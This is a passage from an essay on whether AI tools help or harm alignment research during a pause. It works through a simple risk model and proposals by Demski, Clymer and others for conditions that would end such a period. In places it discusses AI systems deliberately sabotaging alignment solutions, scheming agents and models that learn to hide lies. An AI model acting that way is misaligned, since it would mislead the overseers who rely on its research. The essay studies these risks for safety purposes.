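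It also ignores how long the research takes. Suppose that research takes ten years without tools and five years with them, and that there is a 10% chance each year that people stop waiting. The probability that they wait long enough is then 35% without tools and 59% with them. Using these as the values of *h* gives a risk of 65% without tools and 54% with them, so tools are better. If the annual chance is only 2%, the risks are 26% and 43%, so tools are worse. The case for tools is therefore stronger if a pause is likely to end early.

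There may also be several developers. If four of them each hold back with probability 90%, independently, the chance that all four do is only 66%. Tools that help with alignment research may help people build dangerous systems, which would make holding back harder. Finally, the model leaves out the benefits people forgo by waiting, such as new medicines, so it can't be used to work out how long a tool period should last.

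### Is the problem that AI wrote the answer?

Some researchers think slop is the wrong thing to worry about. One is the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, the commenter in section 2 who doubted that it matters how an AI fails, since people will build superintelligence anyway. His comment appears under *Anti-Slop Interventions?* and in *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*. Byrnes argues that an aligned superintelligence is harder to build than an unaligned one, partly because developers can build the unaligned one by trial and error. He concludes that, with or without AI help, they will probably be able to build a superintelligence before they know how to align it.

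Byrnes adds that people can fool themselves without AI. His example is the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who in Byrnes's opinion already wrongly believes that he has solved alignment.

In terms of the model, Byrnes is saying that *h* is close to zero. If so, the conclusion is right, and a tool that sometimes finds a sound solution can only help. Demski more or less accepts this, agreeing that if leading companies don't care whether their own AI thinks it is safe to proceed, it is a bad idea to share with them almost any insight that makes AI more capable. Much of the disagreement is about how people would behave if they had no solution.

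People also make mistakes without AI, and in the model, two-thirds of the solutions that unaided people accept are unsound. But Bowkis and colleagues think AI-generated alignment research could contain more errors than comparable human research, even after people have reviewed it. Some arguments about superhuman systems might also rely on concepts that people can't follow, in which case reviewers would have no way to find the errors.

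Buck Shlegeris thinks deliberate subversion by AI deserves more attention than critics of AI control give it. This view is compatible with worrying about honest mistakes. A sabotaged solution that people accept counts as unsound in the model and does the same harm as an honest mistake. Sabotage is less of a danger with tools than with agents, but developers would still need to confirm that their tool has no goals of its own.

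### Tools could also show that going ahead is dangerous

The objection I find most persuasive is that AI tools could produce convincing evidence of danger as well as of safety. For instance, a tool might help researchers show that a popular training method makes small models better at hiding lies. If people believed the evidence, *h* would rise.

Suppose *h* would be 0.5 without tools, which gives a risk of 52.5%. With tools, the risk would be 57.5% at the same *h*, so the evidence would have to raise *h* to at least 0.64 to make up the difference. If *h* would already be 0.8 without tools, no increase in *h* would be enough, because even if people are certain to hold back, the risk with tools is at least 40%, which is more than the risk without them.

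Evidence of danger could help more by making people suspicious of unsound solutions. If it reduced the chance of people accepting an unsound solution from 40% to 20%, and they accepted nothing in the other cases, tools would do more good than harm up to an *h* of about 0.67.

People might not ask for such evidence, or might ignore it. On the optimistic side, Byrnes has said that people don't want bad things to happen, so if an AI predicts one, they will ask what they can do about it. But Byrnes has also observed that plenty of people already have money and clever human research assistants, and almost none of them ask those assistants how to prevent existential risks.

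Evidence that a method can fail is also usually easier to check than evidence that it works. A cautious developer could therefore start by using tools only to criticise solutions that people have proposed. Suppose this cuts the chance of accepting an unsound solution from 10% to 5% and leaves the chance of accepting a sound one at 5%. The risk is then lower than without tools for any *h* above zero. But people would be no more likely to find a sound solution. Mistaken warnings would also waste time, and if there were too many, people would learn to ignore warnings.

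### Demski's proposal for better reasoning

A tool period would do more good relative to harm if the tools were more truthful about hard questions. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski proposes making AI more "coherent" in a broad sense. A model should be able to use knowledge from one context in others. It should correct its mistakes instead of defending them, and put valid proof steps ahead of reaching the desired conclusion. It should also recognise the limits of its knowledge. Demski suspects that current models lack this last ability partly because they use the same probabilities to express uncertainty about the facts and uncertainty about which word comes next.

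Demski suggests borrowing ideas from logical induction, a mathematical theory about assigning probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. In this theory, simulated traders bet on mathematical statements and gain or lose money depending on which turn out to be true. Traders who are often right gain more influence over the probabilities, however unconvincing a person might find them.

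This proposal is attractive because it rewards being right rather than being believed. But someone or something has to settle the bets. A proof can settle a bet on a theorem, and an experiment can settle whether a training method also reduces false claims about medicine. A bet on whether a superhuman system will be honest when nobody can check might be settled only after people have relied on the system, if ever. Demski calls the whole proposal conjectural.

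Several commenters worried that reducing slop would also speed up progress towards dangerous AI. Byrnes thinks AI isn't yet dangerous mainly because it can't correctly understand complicated new subjects, and this is more or less the ability Demski wants to give it. Each day of progress on useful abilities would therefore also be a day of progress on dangerous ones. Another commenter had in mind something more like three days of progress on useful abilities for each day on dangerous ones.

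Demski agrees that the work would probably speed up AI in general but thinks it could still make people safer. At present, an AI can do so well on everything people can easily test that they trust it on harder tasks, where its performance suddenly collapses. Demski once watched a developer call a new app-building tool magical after a few simple examples, then grow steadily less enthusiastic over the next few hours. With better tools, people might not become disappointed for months or years, and by then they could have acted on the results.

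The commenters' worry is more serious in a race than in a tool period. If people really keep AI as a tool, they can use a better reasoner without immediately turning it into a more dangerous agent. But a better reasoner would also be a better starting point for anyone who wanted to break the rules.

### Clymer's training for truth-seeking

Clymer's proposal relies more on existing methods. Section 3 described the basic idea, which is to train AI on how people improve their beliefs instead of on the beliefs they hold now. *Training AI to do alignment research* explains how this could work:

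1. People give AI systems research questions and score how well they respond to evidence and whether they identify the important uncertainties.
2. To reduce bias, people choose questions on which the graders have no strong opinions. How student-loan policy affects university enrolment is a better question than whether guns should be legal.
3. They train several systems in slightly different ways. When the developer has an important decision to make, the systems do the equivalent of many months of human research, debate it and give a combined answer.
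4. Before relying on the answers, the developer tests the systems on research that it left out of their training. For example, it could leave out everything after 2020 and see whether they make excellent forecasts and discover the main results of later years.

Most of this would work with tools, though people would have to gather the evidence and run the experiments. Clymer accepts that the plan fails if the AI is badly misaligned, for instance if it only wants approval. A commenter pointed out that the AI must not be able to tell which questions people know how to grade, and that hiding this might mean withholding so much information that the AI became much less useful.

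Bowkis and colleagues raise a more general difficulty. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will learn to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The training can be no better than the existing tests. To find out whether the skill has carried over, somebody has to judge the new experiments, which people couldn't do reliably in the first place. Bowkis and colleagues suggest either developing a theory that predicts when skills will carry over or finding better ways to judge the final task. Researchers could study the second option by taking tasks that only experts can judge and testing which methods help non-experts judge them.

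Clymer's standard for success is that the AI should reach better conclusions than people otherwise would. That is sensible if people have to decide today, but if they can wait, a tool also has to be able to detect when nobody has a solution yet. The tools in the small model arguably meet Clymer's standard, since their accepted solutions are more often sound, yet they still raise the risk when *h* is above 0.4.

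Clymer's proposal seems easier to try soon, and the tests on later research could show fairly quickly whether it is working. Demski's proposal does more to address the cause, but it needs a new kind of training that may not exist for years. A developer could judge both by mixing questions that have good answers with questions the available evidence can't settle, and counting how often the tool answers "I don't know".

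### When a result should end the tool period

People should set the conditions for ending a tool period before it starts, because after years of waiting they will be tempted to accept weaker ones. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) recommends a deliberate pause before any AI-assisted contribution informs an important research decision. It describes how a researcher can offer a tentative idea, have an AI elaborate it, and then put the elaboration into the next prompt as if it were established. After enough rounds, people may forget that the idea began as a guess.

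The following conditions would guard against this and the other failures described so far. They apply to the decision to build one particular system.

- **A definite claim.** The claim names the system and states what it will not do, in words that people chose before they saw the results. "False reports fell to 1% on impossible coding tasks" is not enough.
- **A traceable argument.** A written record shows where each essential step came from and what supports it. At least two people can defend every step without consulting the tool.
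- **Measured reviewers.** The reviewers have shown on planted errors, including errors of interpretation, that they rarely accept unsound work.
- **A serious attempt to refute it.** An outside team has had full access to the models and several months to find a fatal flaw, with a large reward for finding one. Every objection it considers fatal has an answer that the team accepts.
- **A prediction that could have failed.** The researchers have tried the method on a more capable model than the ones they developed it on, after stating publicly what they expected to happen.
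- **No single point of failure.** If any one untested assumption turns out to be false, the estimated risk stays below a limit that people set in advance.
- **A small step.** The new system is only slightly more capable than those on which the method has worked, and people can shut it down and return to the tool period if it surprises them.
- **An independent decision.** The people who decide do not profit from ending the period, and they can extend it without having to prove that the result is wrong.

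The model gives a rough idea of how good the reviewers need to be. If *h* is 0.9, no more than 10% of the additional acceptances may be unsound. Suppose people would accept almost nothing without tools, 20% of the proposed solutions are sound, and reviewers accept 90% of those. By section 3's formula, the reviewers can accept at most 2.5% of the unsound ones. To show this with 95% confidence, they would have to catch about 120 planted errors without missing any. If only 2% of the proposals are sound, they would have to catch about 1,500.

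Ending a tool period by handing alignment research over to agents requires even more. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that such agents must not be scheming, must be good at aligning their successors and making strategic decisions, and must reason well even with little or no feedback. Evidence that one alignment method works would not show that agents meet all these requirements. The paper also recommends handing over to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires.

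Strict conditions will also make people reject some sound solutions. Suppose they reduce the chance of accepting a sound solution from 25% to 15% and the chance of accepting an unsound one from 40% to 5%. If *h* is 0.8, the risk falls from 47% to 21%, below the 27% risk without tools. The strict conditions do worse than ordinary checks only if *h* is below about 0.22. In that case, people would probably go ahead without any solution and ignore the conditions too.
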